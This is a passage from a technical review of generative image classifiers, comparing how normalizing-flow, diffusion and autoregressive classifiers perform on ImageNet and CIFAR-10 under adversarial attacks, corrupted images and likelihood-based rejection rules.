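The flows did not classify damaged images better than the ResNet. On a combined error score where lower is better, the flow trained with β = 1 scored 98.5, the flow trained only on labels 83.4 and the ResNet 78.2. However, as on CIFAR-10, the flows' posteriors became more uncertain on damaged images than the ResNet's. Mackowiak and colleagues acknowledge that these results contradict earlier claims that generative classifiers cope better with changed conditions.

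### What the likelihood still measures

A model that gives all 256 brightness levels equal probability scores exactly 8 bits per dimension, and the ImageNet flows do worse from β = 4 upwards. At β = 4, the flow gives an average photograph a log-likelihood about 108,000 bits lower than the uniform model does, so it must place nearly all its probability on images that look nothing like photographs. The samples that Ardizzone and colleagues drew from their CIFAR-10 flows are consistent with this. Image quality fell as γ rose, and there were signs that the real images did not lie around the class centres used for sampling.

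The flow at β = 4 still detected damaged images with an AUROC of 0.708. A two-sided test only needs a statistic that stays within a narrow range for ordinary photographs and falls outside it for other images, so the density does not have to be accurate. Many image statistics would meet this requirement. With a heavy label weight, the likelihood is one of them, but there is no guarantee about which changes to an image will affect it.

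The flow responds partly to local texture. Mackowiak and colleagues measured how strongly the features at the centre of the final layer depend on each input pixel. For β up to 4, sensitivity fell to half its peak within a region 64 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide. The network's downsampling steps alone would give that width, so the flow made almost no use of more distant pixels. At higher β, the region widened towards that of an ordinary ResNet. A flow that relies on small patches can detect noise and blur, but is less able to detect that two objects do not belong in the same picture.

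Accuracy reveals nothing about how good the density is. Li, Kumar and Pathak make the point with a variation on the mixture of Theis and colleagues, in which the added density ignores the class:

p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x)

The second term adds the same amount to every class's likelihood, so with equal priors the ranking of the classes and the accuracy are the same for any λ above zero. If p_other were concentrated on house numbers, the classifier would label photographs as accurately as before but assign house numbers a very high likelihood.

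### Did the ImageNet detector face an adaptive attack?

It did, though only a limited one. Mackowiak and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 200 photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as its target. They then added a penalty on the detector:

d × (median log-likelihood of training images − log-likelihood of the altered image)²

The penalty pulls the attacked image toward the middle of the accepted range. If every attacked image reached the median exactly, the detector's AUROC would be 0. The experiments used d = 66 and d = 1,000. The table gives the results when the target class has to win by only a small margin. The size of the change is the paper's average distance per pixel.

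| Label weight β | Change, plain attack | Change, d = 1,000 | AUROC, plain attack | AUROC, d = 66 | AUROC, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.917 | 0.855 | 0.753 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.773 | 0.617 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.499 | 0.456 | 0.356 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.650 | 0.616 | 0.376 |
| 32 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.649 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | – | – | – | – |

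All the plain attacks in this table changed the label, including those on the ResNet. Attacks on the flow at β = 1 needed changes about twice as large as those on the ResNet, and almost four times as large if they also had to evade the detector. That is a real increase, but the changes were still hard to see. At β = 2, the recommended setting, the detector did worse than guessing, rating attacked photographs as more typical than genuine ones.

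Even 0.753 is a weak defence. If the scores of real and attacked images were roughly normal with equal spread, a threshold that refuses 5% of real photographs would catch about 25% of these attacks. The figure is also only an upper limit on the detector's robustness, because Mackowiak and colleagues combined the attack's objectives with fixed weights instead of searching for the best weights for each image, and did not try an attack without gradients. A similar gradient attack mostly failed against the CIFAR-10 flows of Fetaya and colleagues, but the boundary attack, which uses no gradients, then succeeded.

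A rejection rule based on the posterior would not have helped. At β = 1 and β = 2, the flows were more than 99.9% confident in the wrong class, even when the attack required only a narrow margin. The ResNet's average confidence was 67%. Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that the generative classifiers seem more vulnerable than the discriminative one, judging by their uncertainty.

The attacked images evaded detection because their contrast was uniformly lower than in the originals. Low contrast raises a flow's likelihood, as it did for Nalisnick and colleagues' flat-coloured images, and this made up for the likelihood lost to the adversarial noise. Most of the flows detected the attack almost perfectly when it had to make the classifier as confident as possible, but the changes were then plainly visible, and an attacker has no reason to require so much confidence.

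Chen, Inouye and Gao later retested the published flow with β = 1 on 100 of the ImageNet classes. It labelled 51.12% of the images correctly, against 91.90% for a ResNet-50. The flow's score is hard to reconcile with the original 67.30% on all 1,000 classes, since choosing among fewer classes should be easier. For the original result, Mackowiak and colleagues averaged predictions over ten crops of each image, but this usually adds only a little accuracy.

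### Newer versions of the repair

Flows have since become much better density models. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced TARFlow, a flow built from transformers and the first model to score below 3 bits per dimension on 64×64 ImageNet. Better density modelling did not make it a good classifier. In *Flowing Backwards* (2025), Chen, Xu and colleagues measured its accuracy at 39.97% on all 1,000 classes. In a version that models compressed images, accuracy fell from 45.97% to 40.22% between 400,000 and a million training steps, while the generated images improved.

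Their fix adds a loss that pulls the flow's intermediate features towards those of a pretrained vision network, which already represents objects well, and keeps the weight of the label unchanged. They apply this loss while running the flow backwards, from latent point to image, so that it disturbs the density model less. Accuracy rose to 57.02%, and the Fréchet inception distance of the generated images improved from 11.76 to 11.25. In an earlier comparison, aligning the first blocks to process the image gave up to 61.63% accuracy but worse images than aligning the last blocks. These results show that a flow can gain class information without losing image quality, but the tests cover only accuracy and generation, so we don't know whether the flow also rejects inputs better.

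Chen, Inouye and Gao tried a more direct form of repulsion by fine-tuning their autoregressive classifier against a frozen copy of itself. The loss rewards the model for assigning a higher likelihood than the copy does when the label is right, and penalises it for doing so when the label is wrong. Accuracy rose from 83.30% to 88.68% on 100 ImageNet classes but fell from 36.0% to 34.8% on sketches of the same kinds of object, so the stronger class signal seems to rely partly on features specific to photographs.

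*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) aims to learn from less data by training an ordinary softmax classifier with a loss that equals the class-conditional log-likelihood up to a constant. Although this objective is generative, the classifier still has no model of p(x), so it provides no density for rejecting images.

Another option is to leave the classifier as it is and model the density of its features. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained a small flow on a pretrained network's features for a single pass through the data. It separated ImageNet photographs from a collection of textures with an AUROC of 0.982, 7.8 percentage points above the previous best. Textures are very unlike photographs of objects, and Cook and colleagues claim strong results only for such distant images. A density over features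 is also vulnerable to the feature-matching attack of Tramèr and colleagues, because two images with the same features receive the same density.

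## Do diffusion and autoregressive classifiers escape these limits?

Diffusion classifiers are far more accurate than flows, and some are much more robust to adversarial attacks. There is much less evidence that they reject the inputs they should. A classifier could label every attacked image correctly, so that none needed rejecting, and still accept an ambiguous image such as a blend of a horse and a truck.

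### Exact likelihoods from a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to estimate the Gaussian noise, of random strength, that training adds to each image, given the noisy image, the noise level and the class. An ideal estimate gives the score, the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest, so these models are also called score-based.

Generating an image usually means removing noise in small random steps. The probability-flow equation is a deterministic alternative that moves each image along a smooth path until only noise remains. At every noise level, the moved images have the same distribution as images with random noise added. The equation therefore acts like a normalizing flow with infinitely many thin layers, and the change-of-variables formula becomes

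log p(x|y) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ div v(x_t, t, y) dt

Here x_T is the noise point where the path ends, p_T is the Gaussian density there, and v is the velocity along the path. The divergence of v measures how fast the equation stretches volume, and it plays the role of the determinant in an ordinary flow. In a flow with one Gaussian per class, the determinant cancels in Bayes' rule, but this velocity depends on the class, so the volume term affects the predicted label.

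Zimmermann and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 images this way, solving the equation once for each of the ten classes. They trained one network with the label as an extra input, because training a separate network for each class, as in ABS, was unstable and led to overfitting. The score-based classifier reached 95.04% accuracy, close to the 95.42% of a similar discriminative network. On corrupted photographs, it averaged 76.24% and the discriminative network 74.42%. Without the noise corruptions, it averaged 75.71% and the discriminative network 80.21%, so its advantage was limited to noise, which it had learned to remove.

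Zimmermann and colleagues then attacked 216 images with projected gradient descent, using gradients computed through the whole equation. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a GPU. Accuracy fell to 0% both under L∞ changes of 8/255 and under L2 changes of 0.5.

For comparison, they list an adversarially trained network at 82.32% accuracy under the L∞ attack and 66.56% under the L2 attack. These two figures appear to be swapped. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) later tested networks from the same source in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. They measured 63.28% under L∞ and 81.05% under L2, each for the network trained against that type of attack.

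Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that accepted blends cannot explain the model's vulnerability, but this conclusion concerns only labels. Their attack did not involve a rejection rule, so it does not show whether a likelihood threshold would have caught the altered images. They also suggest that a robust generative classifier may need a short code, like the one in ABS, whereas a diffusion model's latent space is as large as the image. Later diffusion classifiers are evidence against this explanation because they are considerably more robust despite also lacking a short code.

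### Comparing denoising errors

Most later work avoids the differential equation. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, add noise to the image, let the network estimate that noise once for each class, and choose the class with the smallest average error. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, had the same idea at about the same time. The method rests on a lower bound on the likelihood:

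log p(x|y) ≥ −E[ Σ w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖² ] + constant

where ε is the noise, x_t is the image after adding it at level t, ε_θ is the network's estimate, and w_t is a weight for each noise level.

The resulting score is not a plain likelihood, partly because the bound may be looser for one class than for another. Most of these classifiers also drop the weights w_t and count all noise levels equally. On ImageNet, using the class-conditional diffusion model DiT, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues got 77.5% accuracy with equal weights and 71.6% with the exact bound. At a higher image resolution, the figures were 79.1% and 74.0%.

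Equal weights probably help because the exact bound gives the most weight to low noise levels, where a network can remove the faint noise by looking at neighbouring pixels, whatever the class. At very high noise levels, almost nothing of the image remains to compare with the class. When Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a single noise level to classify photographs of pets, accuracy peaked near the middle of the range. Equal weights shift the score away from fine detail and towards the parts of the image that depend on its class. The flow repairs similarly gave the label more weight, but they did so in training, whereas equal weighting is applied at test time and doesn't change the model's density.

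These scores are also on a different scale from log-likelihoods. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues average the errors over noise levels instead of summing them as the bound does, and a later version by Chen, Dong and colleagues also divides by the number of pixel values. Rescaling doesn't change which class scores highest, but it changes the posterior. If the right class leads each of nine others by 13.8 nats, its posterior is 99.999%. Dividing the scores by 3,072 lowers that to 10.04%. A rule that rejects images whose posterior is spread across classes would therefore need a separate calibration for each scale.

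Random noise also makes the scores unstable. If each class gets different noise, even thousands of draws are not enough to separate the classes. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues use the same draws for every class, which makes the differences in error between classes much steadier than the errors themselves. This solves the problem for classification, which needs only the differences, but a rule for rejecting low-density images needs the overall level of the error, which shared draws do not make more precise.

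### Accuracy without refusal

At the higher resolution, the DiT classifier was about as accurate on ImageNet as good discriminative networks trained on the same images. It scored 79.1%, against 77.7% for a ResNet-101 and 81.2% for the best vision transformer in the comparison. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, it scored 30.2%, while none of the discriminative networks exceeded 20.8%. But ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which may favour a classifier that makes different mistakes. The diffusion classifier had no such advantage on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, two other collections of unfamiliar photographs.

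Other results concern the kinds of mistakes these classifiers make. Clark and Jaini found that diffusion classifiers rely on shape more than texture, as people do, and can match attributes to the right objects where CLIP, a discriminative model of images and text, fails. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) found that the errors of diffusion classifiers agree closely with human errors. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that such classifiers depend less on misleading shortcuts, for example on tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital. These results all concern the label the classifier gives, and a classifier can make human-like mistakes without ever declining to answer.

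A side experiment by Chen, Dong and colleagues shows how little the class contributes to a diffusion model's training loss. To save time, they changed the last layer of their network to produce the noise estimates for all ten classes at once. Trained in the usual way, this version had almost the same training and validation losses as the ordinary one, and its generated images were as good (the Fréchet inception distances were 3.14 and 3.13). Yet it classified only 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.55% for the ordinary version, because its estimates for different classes were nearly identical. They fixed the fast version by training it to copy the ordinary one's estimates for every class.

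### Attacks on a diffusion classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues first gave a theoretical reason to expect robustness. They derived the diffusion model with the lowest possible loss on any finite set of labelled images, and the classifier built from it labelled 100% of attacked images correctly. But the set included the test images, so the classifier compared each input with stored, labelled copies of them. A change of 8/255 leaves an image far closer to its own original than to images of other classes. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that have to generalise.

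Their trained model, using denoising errors alone, kept 35.94% accuracy under L∞ changes of 8/255 and 76.95% under L2 changes of 0.5. They then added a step before classification that shifts the input towards a higher marginal likelihood, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, and called the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier. The earlier PixelDefend defence used the same kind of step with a different model. The table gives their results on 512 random CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, adapted where a defence required it. The DiffPure defence adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

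| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack | L2 attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against L∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training against L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 0.01 |
| DiffPure | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 0.60 |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.01 |
| Exact likelihood (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 15.78 |
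| Denoising errors only | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 9.76 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 1.43 |

Adversarial training works best against the kind of change used in training, while the diffusion classifier resists both kinds without training on attacked images. It also kept 89.45% accuracy against an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, while both adversarially trained networks in the table fell to about 5% or less. The gap between the diffusion classifier and the exact-likelihood classifier is more surprising, since both are diffusion models of the same photographs. A plausible reason is that the diffusion classifier averages errors over many random noise levels, which smooths its score, while the exact-likelihood classifier uses the probability-flow equation to follow a single path from the attacked image. But the models also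 differ in design and training, and nobody has separated these causes in a controlled test.

Smoothing alone cannot explain the robustness. Chen, Dong and colleagues also trained their fast network with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, still using its denoising errors as class scores. This version reached 82.48% accuracy on clean test images and 0% under attack. The robustness therefore depends on the network having learned to remove noise.

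### How far to trust the attack results

The strongest gradient attack on the Robust Diffusion Classifier has to differentiate through the stage that raises the image's likelihood. This stage usually takes five steps, and differentiating through all of them needs too much memory, so Chen, Dong and colleagues mostly approximated the gradient by treating the stage as if it left the image unchanged. They checked the approximation on a version with one step. Accuracy under attack was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with the approximation, a difference of two images out of 512. This supports the approximation for one step, but its error could grow over five.

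They also tried the feature-matching attack that had defeated the variational classifier GBZ, this time matching the class scores of a clean image from another class. It failed, leaving accuracy at 90.04%, compared with 89.85% on unaltered images. Adding a term for misclassification lowered accuracy only to 86.72%. Another attack, which also tried to keep the altered image's likelihood high, lowered it to 77.54%. That attack was again weaker than the standard approximation, so the defence's high accuracy may reflect weak attacks rather than robustness.

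A further concern is how much of the defence's measured robustness depends on randomness. The step that raises an image's likelihood can use all noise levels at each update or a single random one, and both versions move the image in the same direction on average. With an ordinary classifier as the second stage, accuracy under attack was 2.34% using all noise levels and 71.68% using a random one. Chen, Dong and colleagues argue that the random choice truly smooths the classifier, and they found that its gradients varied little between runs. With a diffusion classifier as the second stage, the gap was much smaller, 73.24% against 80.07%, so most of the full defence's measured robustness does not depend on choosing noise levels at random.

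However, defences of this type have often proved weaker than first reported. Chen, Dong and colleagues themselves lowered DiffPure's reported L∞ accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53% by using exact gradients and repeated random draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later evaluation that controlled the randomness in diffusion-based defences and found 16.8% accuracy. These figures are for purification, which passes the cleaned image to a discriminative network, so they do not apply directly to a diffusion classifier. The Robust Diffusion Classifier does, however, use both randomness and an optimisation loop at test time. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, excludes any defence that relies on either, because adaptive attacks have often broken such defences.

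The samples are also small. With 512 images, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, the diffusion classifier scored 58.40% and the best adversarially trained network scored 56.64%, a difference of four or five images out of 256. The diffusion classifier's lead was larger on CIFAR-100, 53.12% to 42.67%, but that test used only 128 images.

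### A guarantee for labels

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, proves that averaging denoising errors over Gaussian noise limits how fast the posterior can change as the image changes. The ball-and-shells counterexample lacked this kind of smoothness. The limit barely depends on the number of pixels, and because it is proved, it holds however strong the attack is. By itself, however, it guarantees little. No image can have a guaranteed L2 radius above 0.39, and the average was 0.156.

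A stronger guarantee comes from randomized smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the label cannot change under any L2 change smaller than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.25, vote shares of 99% and 1% give a radius of 0.58. In practice, a finite number of votes gives a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

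The votes are useful only if the classifier works on noisy images. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore built a version that compares denoising errors only at noise levels above the one already in the image. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, its label was guaranteed to be correct for 82.2% under any L2 change up to 0.25, 70.7% up to 0.5, 54.5% up to 0.75 and 38.2% up to 1.0. The best earlier method reached 76.6% at 0.25, using extra training data. On 64×64 ImageNet images, the guarantee covered 46.3% at 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0.

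These guarantees do not confirm the 75.67% in the table. An L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74, which is beyond every radius Chen, Dong and colleagues report. They are also extremely expensive. With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, one CIFAR-10 image takes 100 million network evaluations. (The paper states a billion, which does not match its own formula.)

### Can a diffusion classifier refuse?

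The certificate can be used to decide which images to refuse. Tramèr proved that a classifier with stable labels at one distance can be turned into a detector for attacks at twice that distance, but his construction needs an impractical search around each image. The certificate replaces that search. If the classifier refuses every image whose guaranteed radius is below 0.5, Tramèr's halfway-point argument shows that any two accepted images less than 1.0 apart must have the same label.

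On the published figures, such a rule would accept and correctly label 70.7% of genuine CIFAR-10 images, and would refuse or mislabel the other 29.3% before any attack. No L2 change below 1.0 to one of the correctly labelled images could produce an accepted wrong label. Without refusal, the guarantee at 1.0 covers only 38.2% of images. The rule works because the label is stable, and it does not use the image's density.

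The rule would do much less against blends. The label must switch somewhere between two photographs with different labels, and the rule has to refuse every blend within 0.5 of that point. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are about 20 apart, so the rule must refuse only about 5% of the line between them. Elsewhere on the line, refusal isn't guaranteed and depends on the votes.

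Few studies have tested refusing inputs by their density. Chen, Dong and colleagues scored ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images with both the lower bound and the exact likelihood of their diffusion model. Both scores separated ordinary images from those with some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise and blur, but not from those with fog or frost. It is unclear whether a classifier should refuse corrupted images, since a horse in fog should still be labelled a horse. Chen, Dong and colleagues' defence has no detector, so their attacks do not test one. Zimmermann and colleagues set no threshold in their blend test.

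At 3.11 bits per dimension, the exact-likelihood classifier uses about 9,550 bits to encode an average CIFAR-10 image, and again knowing the label saves at most 3.32 of them. If an attack makes it classify a dog as a cat, the altered image's log-likelihood as a cat is at least its marginal log-likelihood and at most 3.32 bits above it. A density rule can then detect the attack only if the altered image is itself unusual, because the wrong label adds almost nothing to the score.

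### Autoregressive classifiers

Visual autoregressive models avoid much of the computation. An encoder first turns each image into 680 tokens, arranged in maps from coarse to fine. Multiplying the network's predicted probabilities for these tokens gives their exact likelihood after a single pass per class, but this likelihood does not reflect any image information the encoder discarded.

Chen, Inouye and Gao found that the token likelihood is sensitive to small changes in the encoder's output. Adding a little noise to that output changed 69% of the tokens, although the decoded picture looked almost the same. Averaging the likelihood over ten noisy versions raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 83.30% to 88.26%. This sensitivity would also be a problem for a rule that rejects unlikely images, though the size of the problem would depend on how much the likelihood varies between photographs.

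They also used the coarse maps to discard most classes early, because the right class is nearly always among the top ten after the first five maps, which contain only 55 of the 680 tokens. The table compares the classifier, including the contrastive fine-tuning, with others tested on the same images. MeanFlow belongs to a family of models, related to diffusion models, that predict the velocity from noise to image.

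| Classifier | 100 ImageNet classes | Sketches | ImageNet-A | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.90% | 45.5% | 2.0% | 4.1 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 94.20% | 52.0% | 21.7% | 16.9 |
| Diffusion (DiT), 25 noise samples | 86.32% | 51.6% | 13.7% | 286,288 |
| Diffusion (DiT), up to 250 samples | 90.30% | 53.7% | 16.2% | 415,056 |
| MeanFlow, 25 samples | 50.30% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 296,861 |
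| Autoregressive, plain | 83.30% | 36.0% | 10.3% | 14,105 |
| Autoregressive, complete | 89.32% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 4,649 |

The complete autoregressive classifier is within one percentage point of the diffusion classifier on ordinary photographs and needs 89 times less computation, but it lacks the diffusion classifier's strength on sketches. Chen, Inouye and Gao conclude that this strength comes from learning to remove noise, not from modelling p(x|y) itself. MeanFlow's poor result complicates that explanation, because MeanFlow's training also mixes images with noise. They suspect that its training target adds its own noise to the errors, which hides the class. The sketch and ImageNet-A tests used only ten images per class, so small differences between rows mean little.

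One of the paper's experiments comes closer to testing whether these models can recognise unfamiliar images. It took ten ImageNet classes and trained one autoregressive model on five of them and another on the other five. Choosing the class with the highest likelihood across both models was 77.4% accurate, and the same procedure with diffusion models was 76.0% accurate. A ResNet-50 trained on one group and then the other forgot the first group completely and averaged 41.2%. So each generative model tended to give images from the other group a lower likelihood than the model trained on them did. But this compares two models that together cover every class, and a classifier that has to reject an unknown object has no second model to compare with. The paper's main experiments did not include attacks on the classifier or a rejection rule.

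### Discriminative classifiers trained with diffusion models

Much of the recent work on robustness instead uses diffusion models to help train a discriminative network. Adding images generated by a diffusion model considerably improves adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also adds a loss that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of a frozen diffusion model. In training with 50 million generated images, this loss raised a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.31% to 72.03% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and from 94.35% to 95.13% on clean images. On ImageNet, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42% under changes of 4/255.

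The paper also supports the idea that learning to remove noise matters. Features from a network of the same design that had learned only to classify noisy images gave a robust accuracy of 62.62% on CIFAR-10, below the 63.35% of the baseline without any such features. Diffusion features gave 64.09%.

However, diffusion features do not make a classifier robust without adversarial training. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, trained small classifiers on the features of a frozen diffusion model and reported up to 56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The same classifier scored 44.38% under APGD, which is one of the attacks in AutoAttack, so the higher figure cannot be right if both tests used the same images and settings. When *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* retested another of these classifiers with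 the attack averaged over the random noise, accuracy fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%.

Even when these methods produce robust labels, the resulting classifier has no p(x|y), so it cannot reject an image for being unlikely. It has to rely on its posterior or a separate detector instead.
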